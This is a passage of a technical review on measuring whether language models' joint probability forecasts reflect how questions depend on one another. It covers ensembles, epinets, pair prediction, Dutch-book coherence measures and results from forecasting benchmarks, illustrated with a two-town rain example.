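Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that models violate exchangeability and measure how much this worsens the log score. They prove that the average of a model's predictions over several orders scores at least as well as a single order chosen at random does on average. In the rain example, averaging reduces the excess log loss from 0.066 nats, the mean of the two orders, to 0.034. Averaging can't correct an error that both orders share, such as assuming independence.

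After 256 coin tosses, the next-toss predictions of two Qwen2.5 models were only 0.020 and 0.011 bits worse than the ideal learner's, after a small adjustment to keep probabilities away from zero. But these losses add up in a joint prediction. If the excess stayed at 0.020 bits for each of 100 further tosses, the total loss over those tosses would be 2 bits higher than the ideal learner's.

In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B ordinary multiple-choice questions and told it to answer each one many times in a row, with its earlier answers visible. The average probabilities drifted for about the first five answers and then settled. Adding five ordinary answers to the prompt beforehand reduced the drift, as did further training that rewarded the model for matching its own later predictions.

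Stable predictions were sometimes worse calibrated. On a commonsense test, including the five added answers raised the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.127 to 0.197, although accuracy also rose from 50% to 78%. Combining the added answers with the further training reduced the ECE to 0.067, compared with 0.107 for asking the question once in the normal way.

Newer models are much better at updating when they can reason at length. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, gave models invented protein classes and the exact probabilities of various measurements for each class. Without reasoning, the models' final probability for the right class was over 30 percentage points lower than an ideal Bayesian learner's. With reasoning, Gemma 4 31B matched the ideal learner. For a version with no exact formula, Gemini 2.5 Pro also needed to run code. The prompts supplied the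 probabilities, so the experiment tested whether models can calculate with a known dependence. A model asked about rain in two towns must also estimate how strongly rain in one depends on rain in the other.

### A hidden index shared by the questions

Another approach makes the model's predictions depend on an extra input, the *index*, which represents what the model doesn't know. Each value of the index gives one complete set of predictions for all the questions. The joint prediction averages over the index:

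P(A's answer and B's answer) = average over *z* of P(A's answer | *z*) × P(B's answer | *z*)

In an *ensemble*, the index is the number of a member. Suppose that 11 of 20 separately trained models give rain a probability of 1 in both towns, and the other nine give it a probability of 1/3 in each town independently. The average for either town is 0.7. The average for rain in both is (11 × 1 + 9 × 1/9)/20 = 0.6, as in the true table. The members that give A a higher probability also give B a higher probability, much as if those 11 had predicted a weather front.

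To get a joint prediction from an ensemble, the tester must multiply each member's probabilities for the two answers and then average the products across members, as in dyadic sampling. Sampling several replies from one model doesn't create an ensemble, because the model's knowledge is the same each time.

There is a mathematical reason to expect this structure. *Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning* (2025) considers questions drawn independently from one pool. If the question–answer pairs are exchangeable in sequences of any length, the joint prediction must equal an average over hidden rules. Each rule gives the probabilities of the answers to every question, and the answers are independent given the rule. A model that passed the order test for every sequence would therefore behave as if it had a shared index.

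Someone with access only to a chat window can imitate an index by naming the missing information:

> Suppose a weather front reaches this coast tomorrow. What is the probability of rain in town A, and what is it in town B? What are the two probabilities if no front arrives? How likely is the front to arrive?

Answers of 1 for both towns with a front and 1/3 for both without one, combined with a probability of 0.55 for the front, again give the true table. This works only if the front accounts for all the dependence between the towns, and the person asking has to think of the front in advance.

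An index can also make unrelated questions appear dependent. Suppose half the members of an ensemble give every question a 0.9 chance of yes, and the other half give every question 0.5. The average is 0.7, but any two questions have a predicted covariance of 0.04, even if one is about rain and the other is about the melting point of a metal. Including pairs of unrelated questions as controls would reveal this problem.

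### The epinet

Training many copies of a large model is expensive. The epinet, which did best in the test on altered photographs, is a cheaper alternative: a small network that varies one large model's predictions with a random index. Osband, Asghari and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models via Epistemic Neural Networks*, define the combined output as

*f*(*x*, *z*) = *μ*(*x*) + *σ*(*φ*(*x*), *z*).

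Here *x* is the input, *μ*(*x*) is the output of the large model, and *φ*(*x*) is the list of numbers in its last hidden layer. The epinet *σ* uses this list and the index *z*, a set of random numbers drawn from a bell curve, to compute a correction, which it adds to the output. A standard formula then turns the corrected output *f* into probabilities.

Like an ensemble with prior functions, the epinet includes a fixed random network. The trainable part learns to cancel the variation this network causes where there is enough data. To predict the two towns jointly, the tester draws one *z*, uses it for both questions, multiplies the probabilities, and averages the products over many draws. The large model processes each question once, and only the small network runs again for each *z*.

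Osband and colleagues added an epinet to BERT, an early language model with just over 100 million parameters. They trained it on MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs labeled by whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it, or does neither. At each step, the program compared 40 candidate examples and trained on the four whose predictions varied most with *z*. This matched ordinary training on the full dataset while using half the labels. The average reduction in labels was similar across a wider set of language tasks. When the program chose examples at random, the epinet did much worse and often failed to match ordinary training, so most of the benefit came from choosing informative examples.

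This experiment measured how many labels the model needed, not whether its joint predictions were calibrated. The selection rule also treated each example separately. Drawing a new *z* for every example would have removed all dependence between examples while leaving each example's variance the same on average. The result is therefore evidence that the index helps identify what the model has not yet learned, but it doesn't show whether the index correctly relates one question to another.

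### Training on answers about one subject

A model can also learn dependence directly from examples. Wang, Zollo and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Elicitation of Latent Information Using Natural Language*, trained Llama 3.1 8B on sequences of questions and answers that all concerned one hidden subject, such as a student or a survey respondent. In the rain example, each past day would be a subject, with a text such as:

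> Did it rain in town A? Yes. Did it rain in town B? Yes.

The training shuffled the order of the questions and scored the model only on its log loss for each answer, given all the earlier ones. These losses add up to the joint log score of the whole sequence, so the best strategy is to learn the true dependence. On a new day, a well-trained model would give rain in A a probability of 0.7 and, after reading that A was wet, raise its probability of rain in B to 0.86. Shuffling encourages the model to give the same joint prediction whatever the order of the questions, but doesn't guarantee it.

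Wang and colleagues used three datasets. The first contained 800 objects for a game of Twenty Questions, with answers to 1,200 questions about each, written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The second contained Americans' answers to 1,498 political survey questions, and the third contained students' answers to 938 mathematics questions. The researchers kept the test subjects out of the training data. In each of 10,000 trials, the model could choose from 20 questions about a new subject and then predicted the answers to five others.

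The model chose the questions that it predicted would reduce its uncertainty most. This requires predicted dependence between answers, since a model that treated all answers as independent would predict no reduction from any question. Choosing questions this way gave more accurate predictions than choosing them at random, especially for answers that fewer than 30% of people gave, so the predicted dependence must have contained real information.

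The points on the reliability diagrams were also close to the diagonal on all three datasets after one, four and eight questions, and both confidence and accuracy rose as the model saw more answers. These diagrams show calibration for each target answer separately, given the answers already seen. They don't show whether the model captured how the five target answers relate to one another. They also pool many subjects, so a model that relied too much on some earlier answers and too little on others could still look calibrated.

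This method needs records of many comparable subjects, such as students, survey respondents, or towns if the questions about each town are similar. Unrelated trivia questions are unsuitable because they have no recurring subject from which to learn the dependence.

### Two answers to the same question

Johnson and colleagues train a model to predict two independent answers to one question. Tomorrow's rain happens only once, but a weather simulator can run twice from the same starting conditions. Suppose those conditions determine whether the front arrives, while the showers differ from run to run. The prompt would be:

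> Two runs of a weather simulator start from identical conditions. What is the probability that it rains in town A in the first run? If it does, what is the probability that it also rains there in the second?

A forecaster who can't tell whether the front is coming should answer 0.7 at first and 0.86 after seeing the first run. One who knows the true probability for those conditions should give the same number both times, because the first run reveals nothing new. The title *Experts Don't Cheat* refers to the idea that if seeing another answer improves a model's predictions, its original predictions didn't fully match the true probabilities.

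A model has *second-order calibration* if it correctly reports both the average true probability among the cases it can't tell apart and how much the true probabilities vary among them. Johnson and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to calibration on pairs of answers. If the true probability in a given case is *p*, two independent answers are both yes with probability *p*². Across the cases that the model can't distinguish, the average of *p*² minus the square of the average *p* is the variance of *p*. The model can therefore calculate this variance from its own predictions:

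variance = P(yes) × [P(second yes, given first yes) − P(yes)]

For the rain forecaster, it is 0.7 × (0.857 − 0.7) = 0.11, the front's contribution to the variance.

The main experiment used small photographs that more than 50 people had each labelled. The models had to predict how people's labels would be divided, and also how far their own predictions were from the true shares. The last column comes from a harder version with extra labels and scrambled image centres:

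| Method | Predicted squared error | Actual squared error | Second-order calibration error | Same, harder version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of eight networks | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.039 | 0.134 |
| Epinet | 0.015 | 0.071 | 0.056 | 0.089 |
| Pair prediction, ordinary network | 0.052 | 0.068 | 0.018 | 0.022 |
| Pair prediction, SNGP network | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.009 | 0.011 |

SNGP is a type of network designed to give better uncertainty estimates. The ensemble and the epinet greatly understated their errors, even though both can represent this kind of uncertainty. Giving a model an index therefore doesn't ensure that its predictions vary with the index by the right amount. The pair predictors did better, but they had the advantage of training on the two labels for each image as a pair.

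Johnson and colleagues also trained a small language model to make true statements about digits of π. To detect false statements, they divided the probability the model gave a statement by the probability it gave after seeing the same statement as another person's answer. If the model is calibrated on pairs, one minus this ratio is an upper bound on how often such statements are false. The bound usually held, and filtering statements by this ratio worked at least as well as the alternatives they tried. But the model was not perfectly calibrated, and the ratio sometimes exceeded 1, which would be impossible with perfect calibration.

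In a third experiment, a model learned to cross a frozen lake by imitating experts who always knew where the ice was unsafe. The model could see the unsafe patch only half the time. When it couldn't, it used the same ratio to reject routes that might cross the patch and choose safe ones.

For a question with one fixed answer, the method adds nothing to the single prediction, much like exact repetition in a dyadic batch. The second probability should be 1, so the variance is *p*(1 − *p*), which the single prediction already determines.

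Pairs of answers to one question also can't show whether a model wrongly treats different questions as dependent. Suppose town C is on another continent and has its own weather front, which is as likely as A's but independent of it. A forecaster wrongly assumes that one front decides the weather in both towns. For two simulator runs in A, it correctly gives a probability of 0.6 to rain in both runs, and it does the same for two runs in C, so it has perfect second-order calibration for each town. The mistake shows up only in pairs that combine A with C. For one run with both towns, the forecaster gives rain in A and C a probability of 0.6 when the true probability is 0.49, and its excess joint log score is about 0.14 nats.

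## Checking that probabilities for related questions are consistent

Suppose a language model assigns a probability of 0.7 to rain in town A, 0.7 to rain in town B, and 0.3 to rain in both. These probabilities are inconsistent, because if rain has a probability of 0.7 in each town, the probability of rain in both must be at least 0.4. A set of probabilities is *coherent* if at least one probability distribution agrees with all of them. Testing coherence doesn't require knowing the outcomes, so it works even for questions about the distant future.

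### De Finetti's theorem

The statistician Bruno de Finetti connected coherence with betting in 1937. In his setup, each stated probability is the price of a ticket that pays 1 if the event happens, and the forecaster will buy or sell any ticket at its price. A *Dutch book* is a set of bets on which the forecaster loses money whatever happens. De Finetti's theorem is that probabilities for a finite set of events are coherent if and only if there is no Dutch book against them.

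A bettor sells the forecaster above a ticket on A and a ticket on B for 0.7 each, and buys from it a ticket on "both" for 0.3. The forecaster has paid a net 1.1.

| Outcome | Forecaster collects | Forecaster pays out | Result after paying 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain in both | 2 | 1 | −0.1 |
| Rain in one | 1 | 0 | −0.1 |
| Both dry | 0 | 0 | −1.1 |

One direction of the theorem is easy to prove. If some probability distribution agrees with all the prices, every bet has an expected gain of zero under that distribution, so no combination of bets can lose in every case.

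### Measuring the guaranteed profit

*Revealed Rationality* (2026) proposes using the size of the best Dutch book as a penalty for incoherent probabilities. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, put this into practice. They first list the *atoms*, the most detailed outcomes that the events distinguish, such as the four cells of the rain table. Let *M*ᵢⱼ be 1 if event *i* happens in atom *j* and 0 otherwise, let *p*ᵢ be the stated probability of event *i*, and let *b*ᵢ be the bettor's stake on it, which is negative for a bet against the event. The measure is

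guaranteed profit = max over stakes (min over atoms *j* of Σᵢ *b*ᵢ(*M*ᵢⱼ − *p*ᵢ)),

where the sizes of the stakes add up to at most 1. The bettor chooses the stakes that give the best result in the worst case. This is a *linear program*, a standard type of optimization problem that computers solve routinely. In the rain example, the best stakes are one third on each ticket, for a guaranteed profit of 0.1/3 ≈ 0.033.

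The same number measures how far the probabilities are from being coherent. Changing each of the three by 0.033, to 0.667, 0.667 and 0.333, makes them coherent, and they can't be made coherent if every change is smaller than that. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) credits De Bona and Finger (2015) with showing that measures based on distance and on betting coincide.

Andrews and Sarkar tested models on stock returns because the logical relations between ranges of returns are known in advance. Each prompt listed a stock's previous 60 daily returns without naming the company. The model gave the probability that the next day's return would fall in one of four ranges, or in some combination of them. There were 14 such events, each tested in a separate session. Across all variants, the study collected 365,100 answers from 15 models about 100 stock-days (one stock on one date).

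The average guaranteed profit per unit staked ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Rounding could account for at most 0.00005. The models' Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216, but the rankings by profit and by Brier score had a correlation of 0.91. Coherence also separated the models more clearly, with 101 of the 105 pairs of models showing a statistically significant difference in profit and only 32 in Brier score. A correlation across 15 models on one kind of question doesn't show that coherence causes accuracy, since more capable models may be better at both.

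The experiment most relevant to joint prediction gave GPT-OSS-120B the returns of two stocks at once. The model assigned probabilities to the 14 events for each stock and to the 16 combinations of the two stocks' return ranges. Including these combinations raised the average guaranteed profit by 0.00244 (95% interval 0.00197 to 0.00296), more than the whole profit in the single-stock test.

Part of this increase could have come from asking more questions, because adding events can never lower the measure. Andrews and Sarkar therefore also compared sets of the same size, each with four single-stock events and four combinations. In some sets, the four combinations made up one of the single-stock events, so their probabilities should have added up to that event's probability. The guaranteed profit was 0.00097 higher in these sets than in sets without this link, so the model's joint probabilities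 tended not to add up to its single-stock predictions.

### Checks on conjunctions and conditionals

In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) applied ten checks to questions about real events. They took questions from prediction markets and news articles and used GPT-4o to combine related ones. The forecasters were models such as GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1, with various prompts. For each check, most forecasters answered 500 sets of questions, one question at a time.

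The size of a violation was again measured as a guaranteed profit, but against a market whose prices follow the log score, so errors near 0 and 1 count for more. The table shows how strongly forecasters' average violation on five of the checks correlated with their Brier score. A positive correlation means that less consistent forecasters tended to be less accurate.

| Requirement | Market questions | News questions |
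|---|---|---|
| P(A and B) is within its possible range | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| The same rule extended to three events | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| P(A) = weighted average of P(A given B) and P(A given not B) | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |

The conditional check in the second row can catch errors about dependence that the conjunction check misses. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.7 to rain in town A, 0.7 to rain in town B, 0.86 to rain in B given rain in A, and 0.49 to rain in both. The model passes the conjunction check because 0.49 is within the possible range of 0.4 to 0.7. It fails the conditional check because 0.7 × 0.86 is about 0.6, not 0.49. The 0.86 accounts for the relationship between the towns, but 0.49 would be correct only if rain in one were independent of rain in the other. Catching such errors can't fully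 explain the high correlations, though, because the weighted-average check also involves conditional probabilities and predicted accuracy poorly.

Paleka and colleagues warn that they tested few forecasters and that part of the correlation arises because better models are both more consistent and more accurate. The models' error rates on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with their Brier scores on the same two sets of questions. The conditional check correlated more strongly with Brier scores on both sets.

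OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the strongest reasoning models at the time, failed the conditional check on 41% of the market sets and 66% of the news sets. It failed the conjunction check on about 24% of each. A violation counted as a failure only if it was at least as serious as giving an event a probability of 0.5 and its opposite 0.6.

Newer models seldom break the simplest rule, that "A and B" can't be more probable than A. *OptimismBench* (2026) reports violation rates of 0% to 10% in English for five recent models, three of which never broke it. A model can always satisfy this rule by treating A and B as independent and multiplying their probabilities, since the product is never larger than either one.

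### Separate sessions and shared chats

Models give much more consistent probabilities when they can see their earlier answers. Filbry and colleagues tested three models on 30 scenarios involving opposite statements, reworded questions or a series of thresholds. When each question was asked in a separate chat, almost every combination of model and consistency rule had a violation rate above 50%. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a probability of 0.8 that Nvidia's stock would close below $150 on some day in 2026, but 0.9 that it would close below $140, which can't happen without the first event. When the questions followed one another in one chat, the overall violation rate fell to 10% for Gemini and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4 31B. These rates count every deviation, however small, so they don't show how serious the violations were.

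Andrews and Sarkar found the same effect with GPT-OSS-120B. Asking about all 14 events in one prompt reduced the guaranteed profit almost to what rounding alone would produce. Random variation doesn't explain the incoherence between sessions, because 95% of the model's answers were identical in all five repetitions. The wording of the prompt mattered more, and incoherence could rise tenfold when the person asking added irrelevant remarks, such as a guess of around 70% from someone who admitted knowing little about forecasting.

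A shared chat makes coherence easier because the model can calculate new answers from old ones. After giving 0.7 for each town, it can stay coherent by multiplying to get 0.49 for both. Coherence within one chat is therefore weak evidence that the model's probabilities reflect how the two towns are related. Separate sessions are a harder test, but the tester should use the same instructions in each. *Revealed Rationality* recommends giving the model one fixed role, such as a weather forecaster, since it isn't clear that probabilities given in different roles have to agree.

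### Typed-decision models

A *typed-decision model* answers a yes/no or multiple-choice question with probabilities instead of text. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) tested one called Jev, made by TypeSafe, on 160 items. Each item had three possible labels, of which exactly one applied. For example, one sentence might follow from another, contradict it or do neither. For every label, the researchers asked Jev whether it applied and, separately, whether it did not.

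Over these 480 pairs of opposite statements, the sum of Jev's two probabilities differed from 1 by an average of 0.064. Variation between repeated requests would produce a difference of only about 0.013. For Qwen3.8-27B, an ordinary language model, the average difference on the same questions was 0.293 using its next-token probabilities and 0.122 using the probabilities it wrote out. The next-token probabilities favoured "no" for both a statement and its opposite in 196 of the 480 pairs. How incoherent a model appears therefore depends partly on how the tester obtains its probabilities.

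Unlike the language models in a shared chat, Jev didn't become more coherent when it received all ten questions about an item in one request. Its average error was 0.064 either way.

Joy (2026), in *Do System One Decisions Add Up?*, asked two typed-decision models, Jev and Laya, to classify 2,500 short texts. The models gave probabilities for broad categories and, separately, for the specific labels within them. A category's probability should equal the sum of its labels' probabilities. The mismatch, measured as half the sum of the absolute differences across categories, can range from 0 (perfect agreement) to 1. Its average ranged from 0.219 to 0.349 for Jev on three datasets, and from 0.424 to 0.689 for Laya.

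### Repairing incoherent probabilities

Moving incoherent probabilities to the nearest coherent ones always improves their total Brier score. In the first example, changing 0.7, 0.7 and 0.3 to 0.667, 0.667 and 0.333 lowers the total for the three questions from 0.67 to 0.667 if it rains in at least one town, and from 1.07 to 1 if both stay dry. The improvement can be tiny, and individual forecasts can still get worse. For example, if it rains in A, 0.667 is a worse forecast for A than 0.7.

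This helps explain why adjusting a model's probabilities to make them consistent often helps less than hoped. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that generated related questions, adjusted GPT-4o mini's answers until they were consistent, and used the adjusted answer to the original question. The forecaster became more consistent on the checks used for the adjustment, but did not reliably improve on other checks or become more accurate.

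In *Recovering Event Probabilities from Large Language Model Embeddings via Axiomatic Constraints*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025) asked Gemma 2 9B about dice rolls, whose true probabilities are known. The model's probabilities for an event and its opposite should add up to 1, but their sum was off by 0.13 to 0.14 on average. Dividing both by their sum removed nearly all the incoherence, but the mean squared error rose slightly, from 0.060 to 0.065 on the larger set of questions. The guarantee doesn't cover this method, because dividing by the sum doesn't generally give the nearest coherent pair. For example, it changes 0.9 and 0.3 to 0.75 and 0.25, while the nearest coherent pair is 0.8 and 0.2.

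Joy tried a different repair based on the chain rule, multiplying the probability of each broad category by the probability of each label given that category. The results always added up correctly, but consistency alone doesn't determine which of two conflicting answers to keep. On a dataset of user requests, the repair lowered Jev's accuracy by 22.9 percentage points and raised Laya's by 21.3. On another dataset, it raised Laya's accuracy by 9.2 points but also raised its expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.046 to 0.124.

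### Coherence and calibration

Incoherent probabilities can't all be right. Suppose that for each of 1,000 pairs of questions, a forecaster gives a probability of 0.7 that the answer to A is yes, 0.7 that the answer to B is yes, and 0.3 that both are. If A is yes in 700 pairs and B is yes in 700 pairs, both must be yes in at least 400, so the forecast of 0.3 is wrong. If both are yes in only 300 pairs, A and B can't each be yes in 700, so at least one of the forecasts of 0.7 is wrong.

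Sometimes the direction of the error is also clear before anyone knows the answers. In the study by Li and colleagues, exactly one of three labels applied to each item, but Jev's probabilities for the three labels added up to 1.14 on average. The average probability was 0.38 instead of 1/3, so Jev must have overestimated the probabilities of these statements overall.

Testing the calibration of each question separately can miss incoherence, however. Suppose a forecaster ignores the weather front when asked whether it will rain in A, but takes it into account when asked whether A will stay dry:

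| Day | "Will it rain in A?" | "Will A stay dry?" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 |
| No front | 0.7 | 0.67 | 1.37 |

Both sets of forecasts are perfectly calibrated, because it rains on 70% of all days, and A never stays dry when the front arrives but stays dry on two thirds of the other days. Yet the two answers contradict each other every day, and a coherence check would detect this immediately.

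Coherent probabilities can also be badly wrong. Andrews and Sarkar give the extreme example of a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%. A less obvious example is the forecaster who treats the two rain questions as independent. Those probabilities pass every check in this section and allow no Dutch book, but they ignore the dependence between the towns. A model that gave 0.7 for rain in each town, 0.6 for rain in both, and 0.85 for rain in B given rain in A would be slightly incoherent, because 0.7 × 0.85 is 0.595 rather than 0.6, but much closer to the truth.

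Survey data show that coherence can allow a wide range of answers. *Can Model Answer Probabilities Represent Survey Populations?* (2026) looked at the share of people who had both credit-card debt and a car loan. Given the share with each, the overlap could have been anywhere from 0 to 40.6%, and it was 28.0%. The upper limit equals the smaller share, and the lower limit of 0 means the two shares add up to at most 100%, so the larger is at most 59.4%. Independence would therefore give an overlap of at most 0.406 × 0.594, or about 24.1%. A model that knew both shares could give any overlap from 0 to 40.6% and remain coherent.

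### Fitting one distribution to all the pairs

Even if the probabilities for every pair of questions are coherent, there may be no single distribution that fits all the pairs. Suppose a third town, C, lies beyond B on the coast. A forecaster gives the true rain table for A and B, and the same table for B and C, but treats A and C as independent because they are farther apart. Each of the three tables is valid, and each gives both of its towns a 0.7 chance of rain.

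The tables give a 0.2 chance that A and B have different weather, and a 0.2 chance that B and C do. If A and C differ, B must differ from one of them, so the probability that A and C differ is at most 0.4. But treating A and C as independent gives 0.42. A bettor could sell the forecaster a ticket on "A and C differ" for 0.42, buy tickets on "A and B differ" and "B and C differ" for 0.40 in total, and make at least 0.02 whatever the weather. *Entropic Inequalities and Marginal Problems* (2011) also gives an example of three variables whose pairwise distributions can't come from one joint distribution.

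Testing one pair at a time can find other errors, but not this kind. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) tested 12 models this way in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*. They trained small classifiers, called probes, to estimate from a model's internal activity whether it treats a statement as true, false or neither. For two statements *x* and *P*, they checked whether any joint distribution could produce the probabilities for *x*, for *P* and for the sentence "Given *x*, *P*".

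In this logic, "Given *P*, *Q*" is true only if *P* is true, so it can't be more probable than *P*. In the rain example, the correct value for "Given rain in A, rain in B" is 0.6, the probability of rain in both towns, instead of the usual conditional probability of 0.86.

For every model and subject, at most 0.21% of pairs met all the conditions exactly, but most were close. The typical change needed to meet them was 0.015 per probability for statements about the locations of cities, 0.052 for medical treatments and 0.062 for definitions of words. Some of the mismatch may come from the probes, since the researchers trained separate ones for single statements and conditional sentences.

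Checking whether one distribution fits all the probabilities is harder. According to *Topological Obstructions to Shared Priors* (2025), the general problem is computationally intractable. The linear program needs an entry for every atom, and each additional yes/no question can double the number of atoms. Three towns have eight atoms, but 30 yes/no questions can have more than a billion.

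## What tests of language models on pairs of questions have found

Testing whether a model's predictions reflect how two answers are related requires real outcomes or known probabilities, not just coherence checks. The ForecastBench benchmark uses real outcomes, and its successor, ForecastBench-Sim, uses simulations with known probabilities. A study of partly hidden rooms measures single and joint predictions side by side.

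### Pairs of real events

In *ForecastBench*, Karger, Chen and colleagues (2024) asked 17 language models to forecast 500 single questions about future events and 500 pairs made from those questions. Both questions in a pair came from the same source, such as a prediction market or a database of share prices. The models gave a probability for each of the four combinations of answers and also forecast the two questions separately. Pairs can differ widely in how closely their questions are related. For example, the researchers note that the S&P 500 share index setting a record should be nearly independent of Spain winning the World Cup, but strongly related to a US recession.

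They also surveyed 500 members of the public and 39 superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting geopolitical events. These people answered only single questions. To estimate how they would have done on the pairs, Karger and colleagues treated the two answers as independent. The Brier scores were:

| Forecaster | Single questions | Comparison with pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (median forecast) | 0.096 | 0.076 |
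| General public (median forecast) | 0.121 | 0.096 |
| GPT-4o | 0.133 | 0.130 |

GPT-4o was the best model in the comparison on pairs of questions, but it scored 0.054 worse than the superforecasters. Karger and colleagues describe pairs as a particular weakness of language models. But the gap can't be due to the superforecasters better understanding how events are related, because their joint forecasts treated the events as independent.

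A model could even be right about the dependence and still lose this comparison. In the rain example, suppose a model gives each town a 0.5 chance of rain instead of 0.7, but correctly says that the towns have the same weather 80% of the time. Its four probabilities are 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4. Here are the expected Brier scores, averaged over the four combinations:

| Forecast | Expected score |
|---|---|
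| True probabilities | 0.145 |
| 0.7 for each town, independent | 0.157 |
| 0.5 for each town, correct chance of a match | 0.165 |
| 0.5 for each town, independent | 0.188 |

The model scores worse than the forecaster who ignores the dependence, because its predictions on single questions are worse. Its score of 0.165 is better than the 0.188 it would get by multiplying its own single-question predictions, and only this comparison shows that its joint predictions reflect the dependence.

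Scores on pairs also tend to be lower than scores on single questions for a reason unrelated to skill. Only one of the four combinations of answers to a pair can happen, so most of the forecasts are low probabilities for events that don't occur. For two fair coins, the best possible expected score is 0.25 on each toss but 0.1875 on the combinations. This is probably why both human groups' scores fell by about a fifth in the comparison with pairs. GPT-4o's score barely fell, but it would probably have fallen about as much as the humans', to around 0.105, if GPT-4o had multiplied its own single forecasts. Asking it for the combinations directly therefore seems to have produced worse forecasts than multiplying would have.

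That estimate is rough, and other figures only partly support it. On questions from datasets, such as share prices or counts of protests, GPT-4o scored 0.161 on the single questions that humans also answered and 0.186, with the same prompt, on the full set of single questions and pairs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score rose from 0.138 to 0.169. On questions from prediction markets, where the prompt included the crowd's forecast, both models' scores fell. The human-answered set and the full set didn't contain the same single questions, so differences in difficulty may explain some of these changes.

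A direct test would score each pair of questions twice, once with the probabilities the model gave for the four combinations of answers and once with the product of its separate forecasts for the two questions. ForecastBench collected the forecasts needed for both scores. The four probabilities also imply a probability for each question alone. If these differ from the separate forecasts, the tester should also score the product of the implied probabilities, because that score and the first would differ only in whether the two answers are treated as dependent.

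Even this test might not detect much in ForecastBench. The 500 pairs reuse 500 questions, so each question appears in two pairs on average, and forecasts of the same pair for several dates aren't independent. In the earlier example with a correlation of 0.2, showing a better average log score took about 764 independent pairs. Most pairs in ForecastBench probably have weaker correlations, since the researchers didn't choose them for their dependence.

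The gap between GPT-4o and the superforecasters is also out of date. Lee and colleagues cite a July 2026 article in which the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, judged that AI models had likely matched superforecasters on the benchmark.

### Learning a fact about a simulated game

In ForecastBench-Sim, Lee and colleagues used FreeCiv, an open-source strategy game in the style of Civilization, to test how models respond to new facts. They ran eight games with five computer-controlled civilizations each, paused them at turn 60, and continued each game from there 1,000 times with different random numbers.

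The 24 language models in the study read a report on a game up to turn 60 and gave a probability for a later event, such as a cease-fire between two civilizations by turn 120. The researchers then revealed one fact about turns 61 to 90, such as that a civilization had lost three cities, and asked the same question again. The correct updated probability was the event's frequency among replays in which the fact was true. Each of the 400 cases had at least 100 such replays.

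In the 185 cases where the fact changed the true probability by more than 0.05, the models moved their forecasts in the right direction 86% to 94% of the time.

The models were much worse at judging how much the probability should change. Over all 400 cases, the average size of the change was 0.17 in the forecasts but only 0.07 in the true probabilities. When the true probability rose by 0.1, the forecasts also rose by about 0.1 on average, but individual changes varied widely around that average, so the models were not exaggerating every change by the same factor. Suppose the true probability rises by 0.05 in each of two cases, and the forecast rises by 0.25 in one and falls by 0.15 in the other. The average change in the forecasts is correct, but the average size of the changes is 0.20, four times the true size.

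The excess Brier scores after the models had learned the fact were:

| Forecast | Excess Brier score |
|---|---|
| Average of the 24 models | 0.119 |
| Best model (o3) | 0.089 |
| Average for similar questions in the other games, ignoring the fact | 0.064 |
| True probability before the fact, ignoring the fact | 0.015 |

In these cases, someone who knew the true probability at the start but ignored the fact, and therefore the dependence, would have an excess score of only 0.015. The models' average was eight times as high, so most of their error came from not knowing how likely the event was in the first place. On a separate set of 750 FreeCiv questions with true probabilities from 0.05 to 0.95, the models' forecasts had a correlation of only 0.19 with the true probabilities.

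### Which facts helped

The change in a model's score between its first and second answers is more informative than the final score. On average, the models' scores hardly changed, getting worse by 0.002. This average hides a large difference between kinds of fact:

| How the fact relates to the question | Cases | Average improvement |
|---|---|---|
| It concerns civilizations that the question isn't about | 36 | 0.008 |
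| It is weakly related, such as a change of government | 36 | 0.003 |
| It concerns the same quantity, such as lost cities when the question is about the number of cities | 56 | −0.053 |
| It concerns another quantity, such as lost cities when the question is about territory | 172 | 0.005 |
| It matters only by inference, such as a new war when the question is about a later alliance | 100 | 0.010 |

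Facts about the quantity being forecast made the forecasts worse for 23 of the 24 models, all except GPT-5.6 Sol, even though these facts seem the easiest to use. The models may have treated an early loss as decisive. Most quantities in these games grow strongly after turn 60, so a civilization that has lost three cities by turn 90 still has time to replace them.

The small improvements in the other rows are weak evidence that the models used the facts well. Facts about unrelated civilizations should have made little difference, yet the scores improved by 0.008, about as much as with the most useful kind of fact. A second answer can score better just because it corrects a mistake in the first. Suppose the true probability is 0.50 and the fact raises it to 0.55. A model that moves from 0.30 to 0.50 changes its answer four times as much as the fact justifies, but its excess score, measured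 against 0.55, improves from 0.0625 to 0.0025.

Among the strongest models, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each improved their scores by 0.016 on average, while Claude Fable's score got worse by 0.015. These differences may not hold in other games, because the test used only eight games and one answer per case. When Lee and colleagues resampled the eight games, the 95% interval for the average improvement across all models ran from −0.016 to 0.009.

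### When a large change is justified

The simulator has its complete state, but the models' report contains no map. This difference affects both a model's single forecasts and how much it should revise them.

For example, suppose a simulator's saved state already determines whether the weather front will arrive. In replays from that state, the true probability of rain in town B is the same whether or not it rains in town A. But someone who can't see the front should raise their probability for B from 0.7 to 0.86 after learning that it rained in A, because that rain suggests the front has come. Comparing this correct update with the replays would make it look like an overreaction.

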